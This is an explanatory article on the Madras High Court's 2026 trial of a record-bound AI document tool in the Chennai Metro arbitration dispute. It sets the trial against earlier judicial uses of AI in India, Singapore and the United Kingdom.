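# The Madras High Court's first use of an AI tool to organise case documents

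## The Chennai metro dispute and its large case file

In January 2026, Justice N. Anand Venkatesh of the Madras High Court, the highest court in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, agreed to try an artificial intelligence (AI) tool on the papers of a case he was about to take up for final hearing. The tool, Superlaw Courts, organises, searches and summarises the documents that the parties to a case have filed. The case was a dispute, by then more than ten years old, between Chennai Metro Rail Limited (CMRL), the public company behind the metro in the state capital, and Gammon-OJSC Mosmetrostroy JV, a joint venture contracted to build part of it. The judge hoped to save time searching "voluminous documents", according to The Hindu's *Madras High Court to use AI to retrieve information from voluminous documents* (2026).

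Large business disputes in the Madras High Court go to its Commercial Division, where a single judge hears them. The loser can appeal to the court's Commercial Appellate Division, as Afcons Infrastructure did in a separate case against CMRL. Much of the Commercial Division's work is hearing challenges to private arbitrators' decisions. In late 2025 Justice Anand Venkatesh was hearing many of these, including *M/S.Chendur Associates Vs Union Of India And Others* (2025). The assignment changes, and in November 2026 two other judges, each sitting alone, decided petitions of the same kind. Justice K. Kumaresh Babu decided *M/S Rs Development And Constructions vs M/S Indian Port Rail And Ropeway* (2026), and Justice D. Bharatha Chakravarthy decided *The State Trading Corporation Of India vs Rajni Exports And Imports* (2026).

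### The contract and how it ended

The central government and the government of Tamil Nadu each own half of CMRL, as the court noted in another of the company's arbitration cases, *Chennai Metro Rail Versus Transtonnelstroy Limited* (2025). Its opponent here is a joint venture between Gammon India, a Mumbai construction company, and Mosmetrostroy, a metro builder from Moscow ("OJSC" stands for open joint-stock company). According to Infrastructure Today's *Mosmetrostroy Gammon JV to build tunnels stations*, the joint venture won the last big construction contract on the line from Washermanpet to the airport, which covered tunnels and seven underground stations along Anna Salai, a main road through the city.

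Strictly speaking, there were two contracts. An item on the investors' site MoneyWorks4Me gives their combined value as 1,947 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) and describes more than 6.4 kilometres of twin bored tunnels, with stations from Government Estate to Saidapet. The item labels the packages UAA-01 and UAA-05, but CMRL's later letters to the joint venture use UAA-02 and UAA-03, so its details may not all be accurate.

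The agreement, dated 18 March 2011, gave the joint venture 1,521 days from 2 April 2011, or until about the start of June 2015. The work ran late. Business Standard's *Chennai Metro rail free to scout for new contractor* reports that Gammon attributed this to CMRL's slow handover of the site and to delays in approving the traffic plan and diverting utility lines. Gammon asked for 208 more days, and CMRL refused. Gammon then asked for 419, which would move the deadline to 23 July 2016, and CMRL agreed. CMRL turned down a further request on 15 October 2014.

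Mosmetrostroy then quit the project. Gammon continued, brought the work to about 60 per cent completion, and proposed bringing in an Italian company to help with the rest. CMRL did not take up the proposal and terminated the contracts on 13 July 2015, a year before the extended deadline.

### The ruling of September 2015

Gammon immediately asked the High Court to suspend the termination and to stop CMRL from cashing the bank guarantees that Gammon had provided as security. A bank guarantee is a bank's promise to pay the client on demand, without waiting to learn who was at fault. The bank then recovers the money from the contractor. Indian courts seldom block such a payment. The recognised exceptions are serious fraud and harm too grave for a later judgment to repair.

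Justice K. Ravichandra Baabu ruled on 8 September 2015 that CMRL could hire a new contractor, because the project was too important to delay further, but could not invoke Gammon's bank guarantees. He reasoned that if the banks paid out, they would seek the money from Gammon before an arbitrator had considered the main dispute, while CMRL would lose little by waiting as long as the guarantees stayed in force. He saw the approach to the Italian company as a sign of Gammon's good faith. Manupatra's *CMRL's invocation of Gammon's guarantee would cause irretrievable injustice* (2015) records that he rejected an allegation of fraud on this point, apparently made by CMRL's side.

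The guarantees came to 166.16 crore rupees at ICICI Bank and nine crore at the Bank of Baroda, The Hindu reported, or roughly nine per cent of the contracts' reported value. Gammon had to keep them in force until the arbitration ended. If it let one lapse, CMRL could cash it without notice. Justice Baabu told the parties to take steps towards arbitration within four weeks. He left the arbitrators to decide whether CMRL had been entitled to terminate and whether it owed Gammon some 100 crore rupees for work already done.

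In August 2016 CMRL suspended further business with the joint venture by letter. The joint venture went to court again, calling this blacklisting without a hearing. The petition took nearly six years to resolve. In *M/S.Gammon*, Justice R. Subramanian (2022) recorded CMRL's position that the suspension was temporary and held that it did not bar the joint venture from future tenders for which it qualified.

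### The arbitration and the connected petitions

In an arbitration, the parties agree, usually in their contract, to have private arbitrators, rather than a court, settle their disputes. The arbitrators (together, the tribunal) consider written claims, documents and witness evidence much as a judge would, then issue a decision called the arbitral award. Under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, 1996, an award binds both sides, and the winner can enforce it like a court judgment.

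The tribunal in the metro dispute reached a decision. *Madras HC Permits Use Of Artificial Intelligence System in Arbitration Proceedings* (Sourav, 2026) quotes a passage from the January 2026 order that refers to the "findings of the arbitral tribunal". Press reports of the order omit when the tribunal decided, which party it favoured and how much it awarded.

A batch of petitions came before Justice Anand Venkatesh. Only Supreme Today's *AI Integration in Judicial Processes* lists them all by number, and it is not very reliable. For instance, it attributes some of the project's trouble to the COVID-19 pandemic, although CMRL had ended the contracts more than four years before the pandemic began. Sourav's report independently confirms one number, 247 of 2022, and the others are plausible but unconfirmed. The right-hand column below gives the usual purpose of each type of filing.

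| Petitions, as Supreme Today lists them | What this type of filing usually asks for |
|---|---|
| Arbitration original petitions (Commercial Division) Nos. 247, 248, 250 and 251 of 2022 | That the court set aside an award, under section 34 of the Act |
| Arbitration applications Nos. 291 and 292 of 2021 | Temporary protection, such as an order about a bank guarantee, under section 9 |
| Applications Nos. 2885 and 2887 of 2023 | A side order within a petition that is already pending |
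| Execution petitions Nos. 54 and 55 of 2024 | That the court make the losing party carry out an award, under section 36 |

Supreme Today's description of the two 2023 applications as requests to appoint arbitrators is hard to believe. Filings with a plain "A. No." ordinarily belong to an existing case, as one did in the RS Development petition of November 2026, and there would be little reason to appoint a tribunal in 2023 if petitions from 2022 were already challenging its award. Raw Law's *Madras High Court allows structured use of artificial intelligence in arbitration matters* gives a more plausible account, in which the batch includes applications about bank guarantees and proceedings to enforce an award. This account also fits the parties, since Supreme Today names ICICI Bank and the Bank of Baroda among them, the same two banks as in 2015.

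Since 2015, a section 34 challenge to an award has not by itself stopped the other party from enforcing it. The loser has to ask the court separately for a stay, so challenges and enforcement cases often run side by side.

The numbers come in twos and fours, and a guess based on them is that there were two contracts with an award on each, and that both sides challenged both awards. Supreme Today lists CMRL as the petitioner in some of the matters and the joint venture in others, which fits this, but Bar and Bench's *In a first, Madras High Court green lights AI-assisted record analysis* mentions only one set of petitioners and one respondent.

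The year in a petition's number does not show when the award was made. In September 2025, Justice Anand Venkatesh dealt with petition number 77 of 2021, which challenged an award from November 2014 (Madras High Court, 2025).

### What a court may review under section 34

A section 34 petition asks a court to set an award aside, which the court may do only on grounds that the Act lists. Most of these concern the fairness and limits of the arbitration, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, a party having no proper chance to present its case, or a tribunal deciding something that nobody had referred to it. A court can also set aside an award that conflicts with the public policy of India, which covers fraud, corruption and breaches of the most basic notions of justice. For arbitrations between Indian parties, section 34(2A) adds "patent illegality", meaning a serious legal defect visible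 on the face of the award. A case often involves several of these grounds. For example, the headnote of the Madras High Court's *M/s. Marg Limited Versus M/s. Jyoti Limited*, which Justice Anand Venkatesh decided in December 2025, cites the provisions on excess of jurisdiction, public policy and patent illegality.

The court may not hear the case again. Section 34(2A) forbids setting an award aside merely because the tribunal applied the law wrongly, or by weighing the evidence afresh. If two readings of a clause were both reasonable and the tribunal picked one, the judge must accept that reading even if he would have picked the other.

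Although the judge is looking only for glaring faults, he cannot rely on the award alone, because of how the Supreme Court has explained patent illegality. In *Associate Builders v. DDA* and *Ssangyong v. NHAI*, the standard authorities on the point, the court treated a finding as perverse if it rested on no evidence or if the tribunal had ignored vital evidence in reaching it. Neither fault is visible from the award alone. If an award states that CMRL handed over a site four months late, for example, the judge has to check the file to see whether any evidence supports the four-month figure.

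Suppose the tribunal did make that finding (the example is invented, though late handover was one of Gammon's actual complaints), and CMRL's lawyers argue that no evidence supports it. The finding stands if Gammon's lawyers can point to one letter or site report, even a weak one, from which a reasonable tribunal could have drawn that conclusion. If CMRL instead argues that the tribunal overlooked a signed handover certificate, the judge has to see the certificate and find out whether the tribunal dealt with it elsewhere in the award or was never shown it. Applying this narrow legal test can therefore still mean searching for a single page among a great many.

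The Supreme Court's 2024 judgment on the Delhi airport metro line shows how important a single document can be. The court held that the tribunal had, among other errors, overlooked a safety certificate for the line, and that this helped to make the award patently illegal. The court had to reverse its own earlier decision, and the winner had to refund money it had received under an award the courts had already enforced, according to Pinsent Masons, an international law firm. Justice Ujjal Bhuyan, a Supreme Court judge, said in July 2026 that the ruling had caused "the most extensive damage to arbitration in India", according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court's 'Delhi Metro' Judgment Caused Extensive Damage To Arbitration In India* (2026). Parties choose arbitration to get a final decision, and the decision is less final if a court will search the evidence for something the tribunal missed. But even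 a judge who shares that concern needs to see the relevant pages before he can reject a claim that the tribunal missed something.

### The size of the file

Construction awards make this worse because they consist of many separate claims, each with its own trail of letters and measurements. One of the petitions in the September 2025 case before Justice Anand Venkatesh contested the tribunal's treatment of ten claims, six in part and four in full. In a dispute over Mumbai's first metro line, the Bombay High Court (2026) took 163 pages to decide a section 34 petition against a majority award, with one arbitrator dissenting from the award. Construction World's *Bombay High Court Partly Upholds Metro One Arbitral Award* reports that the judge upheld parts of the award and struck out several of the largest claims. To divide an award this way, a judge has to go through it claim by claim.

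The record in the Chennai case, which includes the pleadings, the evidence and the tribunal's papers, has no published page count. Supreme Today reports "thousands of pages", which is likely given the two tunnelling contracts and the batch of connected petitions, but the figure does not appear in the passages that other outlets quote from the order. Bar and Bench and The Hindu describe the record only as "voluminous".

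Software that answers questions about such a file in ordinary sentences generally relies on a language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It composes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. The same ability lets it summarise a passage it is given.

A hallucination is a statement by an AI model that its sources do not support, such as a date that appears in none of the documents. It happens because the model produces likely words, which are sometimes false but read as smoothly as the rest of the text. In a section 34 case, a summary that mentioned a nonexistent site report could make an unsupported finding appear to be based on evidence.

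## How courts used AI before January 2026

Indian courts had been using AI for about six years by the time of the Madras order, mostly for tasks where a mistake was unlikely to decide a case. Software translated finished judgments, transcribed court proceedings and checked new filings for missing pages. Some programs could also summarise the papers of an ongoing case for a judge, but there is little evidence that judges relied on them.

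### Translating judgments

The Supreme Court launched its translation software, SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software; "Vidhik Anuvaad" is Hindi for "legal translation"), in November 2019, according to *India* (2025), a survey of AI in the country's justice system by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. India's higher courts work mainly in English, which many litigants cannot read, and SUVAS translates the courts' judgments into Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other Indian languages. The Supreme Court works on the translations with the National Informatics Centre, the central government's IT agency. Committees at the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee translation quality, according to *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), an overview from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

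The published counts of its output conflict. The Oxford survey gives a running total of 31,184 judgments in 16 languages. The Supreme Court of India's *White Paper on AI* (2025) gives about 36,000 judgments in 19 languages for 2023 alone, which is hard to reconcile with a lower running total two years later. The White Paper also gives 36,000 as the size of the whole collection of judgments used by a separate research tool, so someone may have mistaken one number for the other.

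There is only indirect evidence of the translations' quality. Each one carries a disclaimer saying the court is not responsible for mistakes. The developers also had difficulty because regional languages lack agreed words for many legal terms. The Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, has been compiling a common vocabulary. Because the court has already decided the case in English, a bad translation can mislead its reader but cannot change the result.

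### SUPACE, the research portal of 2021

The closest Indian predecessor of Superlaw Courts is SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency. S.A. Bobde, then Chief Justice of India, launched it on 6 April 2021, according to a comment by the law university NLU Jodhpur. ManCorp Innovation Labs, a startup of about 40 people, helped to build it. BloombergQuint reports that ManCorp had already tested a chatbot for reviewing documents in the Jharkhand High Court and, in the Patna High Court, a program that suggested which judge should hear a case based on each judge's experience of the subject. The company's chief executive said that SUPACE used features from both pilots.

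The Oxford survey divides SUPACE into four parts. "File preview" converts the case file, usually a set of PDFs, into searchable text. A chatbot takes typed or spoken questions, gives an overview of the case and suggests what to ask next. "Logic gate" sorts the facts extracted by the software into synopsis, frequently asked questions, evidence and case law. "Notebook" is a word processor in which the judge can assemble those extracts into a summary or dictate notes. In a case like the metro dispute, a judge could in principle ask when CMRL handed over a station site, read the answer and paste it into a summary without leaving the program.

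Bobde said that AI should stay out of decision-making, and SUPACE does not seem to have come close to it. Almost five years after the launch, the Press Information Bureau described the portal as experimental and not yet in regular use by judges. The White Paper, published only three months earlier, says that SUPACE was already reducing the time judges spent on research and document review. The Bureau's account is more specific and less flattering to the government, which makes it easier to believe. Neither account includes a test of how accurately the software extracts facts, so a High Court judge considering a similar tool in 2026 could learn little from the Supreme Court's experience.

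Two other products may have come closer to everyday use on case papers. The National Informatics Centre developed AI Saransh (*saransh* is Hindi for "summary"), which summarises the parties' pleadings so that a judge can quickly see what they disagree about. The White Paper briefly describes it as currently in use but gives no figures. Nyaay AI is a commercial platform with products for filing checks, transcription, translation and the analysis of judgments. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice says the Supreme Court and 16 of the 25 High Courts use the platform, but does not say which products each court uses.

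### Transcripts and defective filings

The Supreme Court uses a system called TERES to transcribe oral arguments as lawyers speak. It has used the system mainly in hearings before Constitution Benches, the panels of five or more judges that hear major constitutional questions. The text appears on screens in the courtroom. People do the final check of the transcripts, which the court later posts on its website. By early 2026 the court was gradually extending transcription to ordinary hearing days. The White Paper lists the Delhi High Court as another user of TERES.

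Lower courts have also tried speech recognition on witness testimony. In 2024, the Tis Hazari Courts in Delhi set up a pilot courtroom where software transcribes what witnesses say. Errors matter more there than in a transcript of legal argument, because the written deposition becomes evidence. If the software drops a "not", the record reverses the witness's meaning. But the judge, the witness and both lawyers are present and can object while they still remember the answer, which isn't possible for someone reading a summary of a ten-year-old letter.

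The Supreme Court's registry, the office that accepts new cases, has worked with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras on software that looks for defects in filings. Registry officials traditionally check each petition for missing annexures, incomplete affidavits and wrong formatting, and send it back if they find any. The IIT Madras team trained its models on thousands of past filings to recognise these defects. The software also uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a scanned page into searchable text.

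By March 2025 the Supreme Court had opened the prototype to 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases there, according to a government answer in the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025). The registry was testing further prototypes with IIT Madras to help cure defects and to extract metadata, the case details that a court's database needs. The government also said that the Supreme Court used no AI in making decisions. In February 2026 the defect checker was still being piloted. The official accounts do not report how many defects it catches or how often it flags a sound petition. A false alarm would probably take up some of a lawyer's time, and an official could still overrule the software.

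### Adalat AI

Adalat AI, a nonprofit named after the Urdu word for court, began by addressing the shortage of court stenographers. Its co-founder Arghya Bhattacharya said in a talk published as Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025) that nine in ten Indian courts have no stenographer. In those courts, the judge writes down testimony by hand while everyone else waits. Adalat AI's main product turns speech into text in several Indian languages. Judges use it to record witnesses and to dictate orders and judgments. A second product helps judges manage their daily list, which can include 50 to 100 cases. It pulls up the list and gathers the background to each case, so that judges do not have to search for the right pages between hearings.

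Adalat AI spread quickly. According to the Oxford survey, it was in more than 3,000 courts across eight states in September 2025. A month later, Bhattacharya said it was in more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine states. He said this was 10 to 15 per cent of the judiciary, but later in the same talk he said it was 20 per cent.

Bhattacharya said that a judge who used to record three witness depositions a day could now record six to eight, and that this would shorten cases by 30 to 50 per cent. Stanford's written summary attributes these results to randomised controlled trials, in which researchers compare judges who get the software with judges who do not. In the talk, however, Bhattacharya described such a trial as still under way, so these are early figures from the software's maker. A judge who records twice as many depositions also may not finish twice as many cases, because absent witnesses,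 busy lawyers and adjournments delay cases too.

A third Adalat AI product resembles what Justice Anand Venkatesh agreed to try. Bhattacharya gave the example of a 1,000-page charge sheet, the document in which the police set out their accusations and evidence. The judge asks a question, and the software finds and highlights the relevant passages. He said that, unlike ordinary AI summaries, the answers come with citations to the document. He called this a much more advanced use than transcription, and said the nonprofit had deliberately started with speech-to-text because it demands little reasoning and carries "no risk of hallucination". Speech recognition software does in fact sometimes write down phrases that nobody spoke, but it was still sensible to start there. The deployment figures from the talk are for Adalat AI as a whole, so they do not show how many judges used this product.

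### Judges who consulted ChatGPT

In the court uses of AI that drew the most press attention, a judge typed a question into ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, and wrote about it in the order. These uses involved no court software.

Justice Anoop Chitkara was probably the first judge in India to use the chatbot in this way. Malik, reporting for The Tribune, called his order of 27 March 2023 "perhaps, the first legal decision in the country" to do so. In *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another* (2023), a man accused of taking part in a fatal group attack in Ludhiana asked the Punjab and Haryana High Court for bail. Chitkara refused, citing the victims' injuries, the complainant's naming of the accused, a blade that the police had recovered from him and two earlier cases of attempted murder. He also reasoned that cruelty in an attack should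 ordinarily count against bail.

ChatGPT appears only after that, under the heading "Post-reasoning". Chitkara wanted a worldwide view and asked it: "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?" ChatGPT replied that this depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction, that a judge may be less inclined to grant bail or may set the amount very high, and that the presumption of innocence still applies. It cited no statute or judgment. Chitkara added that the passage was not an opinion on the merits and told the trial court not to refer to it.

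ChatGPT's answer does not appear to have affected the decision. None of Chitkara's reasons depend on it, and it is too vague to have changed the outcome, although the order of the paragraphs does not prove when he typed his question. A commentator for the legal publisher SCC Online wrote that Chitkara had used ChatGPT "only to discard it".

A Manipur High Court judge used ChatGPT for research in a case brought by Md Zakir Hussain, a member of the Village Defence Force, a body of local volunteers who assist the police. Hussain was guarding the lock-up at Thoubal police station on 2 January 2021 when a prisoner escaped, and the police removed him from the force the same day without a hearing. When he challenged the removal, Justice A. Guneshwar Sharma directed the state to explain its procedure for removing members of the force, but the state's affidavit did not do so. The judge wrote that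 he was therefore "compelled to do extra research through Google and ChatGPT 3.5", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Manipur High Court uses ChatGPT for research to pass order*.

ChatGPT gave the Manipur High Court judge background on the Village Defence Force (VDF). The passages that The Hindu quotes from the May 2024 order describe why Manipur set up the force, how its volunteers train and what they do. Sourav (2024) reports in *Manipur HC Relies on ChatGPT Research to Reinstate Dismissed VDF Personnel* that ChatGPT supplied no details about the force's conditions of service, which the judge needed.

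Through further research, the judge found a memorandum from the state's Home Department that requires the police to notify a member of the charges and let him explain himself. It is unclear from press accounts how the judge found it, but Google is more likely than ChatGPT 3.5, because the memorandum dates from October 2022, after the chatbot's training data ended.

Headlines overstated the chatbot's role. Even the memorandum did not decide the case, because it came out 21 months after the removal. The order's operative passage, quoted in News Arena's *AI in Manipur Court helps soldier get job back* (2024), only notes the memorandum. The court relied on natural justice, the principle that nobody should suffer a penalty without a chance to answer. It followed its earlier decision in *Nasim Bano*, which requires the state to hear an employee before a removal that damages his reputation, even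 if no written rule requires a hearing. The court reinstated Hussain with half his lost pay. The state could still hold a proper inquiry within three months, according to The Sangai Express' *With help of AI, HC reinstates dismissed VDF man* (2024).

Justice Sharma's use of AI is still somewhat troubling because the description of the force came from outside the case, and no report mentions that he showed it to either side before putting it in his order. A record-bound tool, one limited to the documents filed in the case, avoids that problem. But it would not have helped him, because the state had left the answer out of its papers.

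In a trademark case in August 2023, lawyers for the shoe designer Christian Louboutin gave the Delhi High Court a ChatGPT answer as evidence that his red soles were famous. The court ruled for Louboutin but rejected the answer, holding that a chatbot's responses cannot be the basis for deciding questions of fact or law.

The Supreme Court of India's White Paper also describes a property dispute in which a judge asked ChatGPT how a satellite-based surveying method works. Its text dates this to January 2025, but a footnote gives January 2024. The text is probably right, because another footnote dates a news report of the Manipur case to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

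The White Paper describes such uses as "limited and cautious", which fits Chitkara well enough. But it also recounts two failures in which AI output did enter the reasoning of a decision. A trial judge in Karnataka used a generative AI tool to draft parts of a judgment and cited precedents that did not exist. The Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, which hears tax disputes, had to withdraw an order that relied on fictitious judgments. Both incidents became public in early 2025.

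### The Kerala policy

In July 2025 the Kerala High Court issued a policy on the use of AI, which the Oxford survey describes as the first state policy of its kind in India. It covers the judges of Kerala's district courts, which rank below the High Court, and the employees who help them with judicial work. Anyone who breaks it may face disciplinary action.

The policy allows AI "solely as an assistive tool", under strict human supervision, and forbids using it to replace decision-making or legal reasoning. Judges and staff may use only tools that the Kerala High Court or the Supreme Court has approved. A judge, a member of the judicial staff or a qualified translator must verify everything a tool produces. Each court must keep a "detailed audit" of each time it uses AI, and everyone covered by the policy must attend training on the ethical, legal and technical aspects of AI.

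The rule on approved tools probably restricts judges the most. A Kerala district judge who wanted to do what Justice Sharma did in Manipur could not use ChatGPT, however careful he was with the answer, until one of the two courts approved it. The audit would then record his use of AI even if his order never mentioned it, but the Oxford survey's account of the policy mentions no duty to tell the parties.

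Three months later, after a pilot in a few districts, the High Court required courts across the state to record witness depositions with Adalat AI from 1 November 2025. Bhattacharya believed that no other judiciary in the world had ordered anything like it. The requirement is consistent with the earlier measure, since both leave the choice of software to the High Court rather than to each judge.

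Kerala's policy did not apply to the Madras High Court, which is in another state and is not a district court. India had no statute on AI in courts either, and the Supreme Court did not publish its draft national rules until June 2026.

### Singapore's summaries for small claims

The two closest precedents for the Madras trial came from abroad in the late summer of 2025. One was in Singapore, where the Small Claims Tribunals deal with minor disputes between people who represent themselves. Cheng (2025), in *Singapore Courts rolls out new AI tool*, reports that the tribunals' magistrates could generate AI summaries of their cases from 10 September. The Singapore judiciary developed the tool with Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. They had worked together since 2023 and had already launched a tool that translates court documents into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

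Each summary sets out the claimant's and respondent's cases, the facts and evidence each relies on, and the legal and factual issues between them. The courts said they use the tool because people now file large volumes of WhatsApp messages and emails, which the magistrate has to get through before the hearing. The designers restricted the tool to factual summaries, so it does not give legal advice on the particular case.

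The parties were also to get access so they could see each side's main points and prepare their arguments. Cheng's report gives November as the starting date in one place but describes the date as still to come in another.

### VP Evans v HMRC

The British example is a single decision, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), in which Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal dealt with eleven tax appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. He had to decide whether HMRC, the United Kingdom's tax authority, should give the taxpayers more documents, not who owed the tax. HMRC said it had already searched nine boxes and disclosed 417 documents. McNall found the search inadequate and ordered a new one for the tax returns and related forms. He narrowed the request for correspondence and refused the request for HMRC's internal papers and its exchanges with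 foreign tax authorities.

At the end of the decision, the judge wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, mainly to summarise the documents. British judges can access it through a private platform that keeps what they enter confidential. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. He wrote that he alone had weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order.

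Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described this as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. The headline goes slightly further than McNall's own account, although his word "principally" allows for some other use that he did not describe.

McNall also explained that he thought the case suitable because it raised a single procedural question, both sides had put their whole argument in writing, and there was no hearing or witness whose honesty he had to judge. A section 34 petition shares some of these features, since the judge works mainly from papers, but it involves more material and higher stakes. McNall had five written submissions and their enclosures, and a mistake would have made the search for documents too wide or too narrow. A mistake in the Chennai case could contribute to an arbitral award being wrongly set aside or upheld.

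AI did much the same job in both countries, condensing what the parties had filed without researching the law. Singapore announced its tool publicly before the parties had access to it, whereas McNall told the parties in his decision, when it was too late for them to object to the method. He pointed out, though, that judges generally need not describe their preparatory work.

They also differed in who could catch an error. If the summary says that a buyer in Singapore complained in June, but his messages show that he complained in April, he can tell the magistrate before the hearing. That works only if both are reading the same summary, which Cheng's report does not make clear. The report also doesn't describe any routine for magistrates to check the text themselves. In *VP Evans* the summaries stayed with the judge, so the taxpayers and HMRC had to trust that he had compared them with the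 originals. He could do that in full with five submissions, but a judge who uses AI because the file is too long to search by hand cannot check its summaries by reading the whole file.

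## The order of 28 January 2026 and what followed in the case

Justice Anand Venkatesh heard the metro petitions on 28 January 2026. Bar and Bench reports that the hearing included a demonstration of the Superlaw Courts software in open court, in which the judge and the lawyers for both sides took part. The judge then issued a common order covering all the petitions. It approved a trial of the tool and set dates for the final hearing, but did not rule on the metro contracts or the arbitrators' findings.

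Sivanandaraj, a Senior Advocate (a rank that Indian courts confer on leading barristers), appeared for the petitioners with P.J. Rishikesh. K. Harishankar appeared for the respondent. According to Supreme Today, Sivanandaraj represented the joint venture and Harishankar represented CMRL.

### The demonstration and the note

It is unclear who ran the demonstration or who first suggested the tool, though The Hindu credits the choice to the judge, with counsel's agreement. It is also unclear which documents the demonstration used. The metro papers would have been a harder test than a small, clean sample, and the lawyers knew those papers, so they would have been more likely to notice a wrong answer.

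The judge and the lawyers also had a detailed note on how the tool works, which became part of the court's record. The note describes Superlaw Courts as record-bound. If the documents filed in the case do not contain an answer, the tool is supposed to report that it found nothing. Each output should come from an identifiable part of the record, so that a lawyer or the judge can look up the context.

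Press reports often present the note's words as the judge's own. One example is the statement that the system does not "draw conclusions, assess credibility, interpret intent, or express legal views". Supreme Today quotes it as part of the note, but Sourav attributes it to the court and The Hindu to Justice Anand Venkatesh, although the Hindu article also reports that the judge "was told" much else about the tool. The most likely explanation is that he copied large parts of the note into his order. The most quoted phrase, "an exceptionally organised and cautious record assistant", probably came from the note too, since it reads like the last line of a product description.

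If that is right, the order's statements about what the tool will never do are promises from whoever wrote the note, most likely the people offering the tool. The judge repeated them, but the quoted passages do not suggest that he tested them beyond watching the demonstration.

His own assessment was more guarded. Sourav quotes him as recording that both sides and the court were "prima facie" satisfied with the "working method of the algorithm". Judges use "prima facie", Latin for "at first sight", for a view they may change when they know more. The satisfaction covered only the method, so whether the tool gave correct and useful answers on this file was still a question for the trial.

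### Consent and the legal basis

The judge conducted the experiment "with the consent of both parties", according to *HC agrees to consider an AI Analysed Arbitral Record* (2026), a short report on the site LatestLaws. That consent may be the only legal basis for the order, because none of the passages quoted from the order cites a statute or court rule on AI.

Supreme Today names Article 226 of the Constitution and section 151 of the Code of Civil Procedure as the legal basis. No other report mentions either provision. Section 151 is at least plausible, since it preserves a civil court's inherent power to make orders that justice requires. Article 226 is an odd choice because it lets a High Court issue writs, mainly against public authorities, and these were petitions under the Arbitration Act.

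Supreme Today and Raw Law also attribute arguments for and against the tool to counsel on each side, but the direct quotations contain no such arguments. They show that counsel took part in the demonstration, were provisionally satisfied and agreed to the next steps. The quotations also don't support Supreme Today's prediction that such a tool could cut hearing times by 30 to 50 per cent. The co-founder of Adalat AI had used the same range, but for transcription software.

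### A week of use by counsel

Counsel were to use Superlaw Courts for one week and then report on its effectiveness. The published passages do not define effectiveness, list test questions, set an acceptable error rate, or require the two sides to run the same searches. The report could apparently be oral, perhaps a few sentences at the start of the next hearing.

Still, these lawyers were good people to ask, because someone who has worked on a dispute for years remembers particular letters and can check whether the tool finds them. If Harishankar knew of a letter in which CMRL refused an extension of time, he could ask the tool about extensions and see whether the letter came up. It would be harder for him to notice that the tool had missed a document he had forgotten, and harder still for a judge new to the file.

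The two sides might also have wanted different things from the tool. A single document can be enough to answer the argument that no evidence supports a finding, so on that argument, at least, a tool that often overlooks documents would do more harm to the side defending an award. If both sides had challenged the awards, as the petition numbers suggest, each would have had reason to test whether the tool overlooked documents.

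### The interaction log

The judge directed that a separate link give access to the interaction log, which was to record all questions put to the tool by the court and both sides' lawyers, along with the tool's responses. The log was to be open to "anyone who wishes to ascertain the level of interaction", wording that does not limit access to the parties.

Including his own questions was a considerable concession by Justice Anand Venkatesh, because he was offering to publish some of his preparatory work. Judge McNall had noted in the British tax case that judges generally need not describe such work. If Justice Anand Venkatesh asked the tool three times about the handover of one station site, anyone could see that the point had occupied him.

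According to Supreme Today, he explained that the log would "create a comfort level for any person, who reads the order", and that the reader would be able to see how much help the court had sought from the algorithm "while deciding the case". This suggests that he meant the final order and that the link would accompany it, but the quoted passages do not make clear whether the log would already be open during the trial week. The timing matters a great deal to the lawyers, because the searches they make while preparing an argument reveal their plans. If an opponent could read those searches the same evening, a lawyer would probably save his most revealing questions for a manual search. He would have much less reason to worry if the log opened only with the judgment.

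The order of 28 January was a commitment to publish a log, as the judge wrote that a link "will be provided".

### The draft order

The most ambitious part of the plan was a draft order, an AI-assisted statement of the case that both sides would check before the judge decided the case. It was to set out the facts and both sides' arguments, which Sourav quotes as "covering the pleadings, evidence, and findings of the arbitral tribunal". Indian judgments commonly begin with this kind of material and then give the judge's reasons. The tool was to help with the opening part, and the judge would provide the reasons himself.

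To give another invented example, the draft in the metro dispute might record that the tribunal had found a site handover late, that CMRL said no evidence supported the finding, and that the joint venture relied on a certain letter. The judge would decide whether a reasonable tribunal could have relied on the letter, and the draft was not supposed to address that question.

The judge wrote that a draft order "will be prepared", which could mean by him, by his staff or by counsel working together. The reports also do not explain how much of the draft the tool would write. A judge could ask for short summaries of ten letters and write the facts himself, or use AI much more by asking for the complete narrative and editing it. Bar and Bench describes the draft only as prepared "with AI assistance", which could mean either.

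Once drafted, the document would go to both sides to verify "the accuracy of recording the facts of the case and the submissions", as well as the pleadings and the evidence. The judge did not expressly include the tribunal's findings in this list, although the draft was to contain them and a section 34 petition challenges them. The omission is probably loose wording. Supreme Today's version of the passage ends the list with "etc.", which Sourav's version omits, and either side's lawyers would very likely point out a misstated finding.

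The quoted passages include no procedure for resolving disagreements over the draft. For example, the joint venture might want a letter described as a complaint about late handover, and CMRL might want it called a routine progress update. Presumably the judge would have read the letter and chosen the wording himself.

### When the use of AI was to end

The judge wrote that when the draft was circulated, "the reliance placed on Artificial Intelligence also comes to an end". Bar and Bench reports that the final decision would be entirely his.

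The reports differ slightly on when the tool's role ends. In the quoted words of the order, it ends when the draft goes out to the parties. Bar and Bench's summary places the end after the drafting and verification stage, and *HC agrees to consider an AI Analysed Arbitral Record* mentions giving the parties access to the tool so they could verify drafts before they became final. The order's own wording should prevail. On that reading, a lawyer who doubted a sentence in the draft would have to find the original document without Superlaw Courts, or at least the court would not rely on anything he got from the tool.

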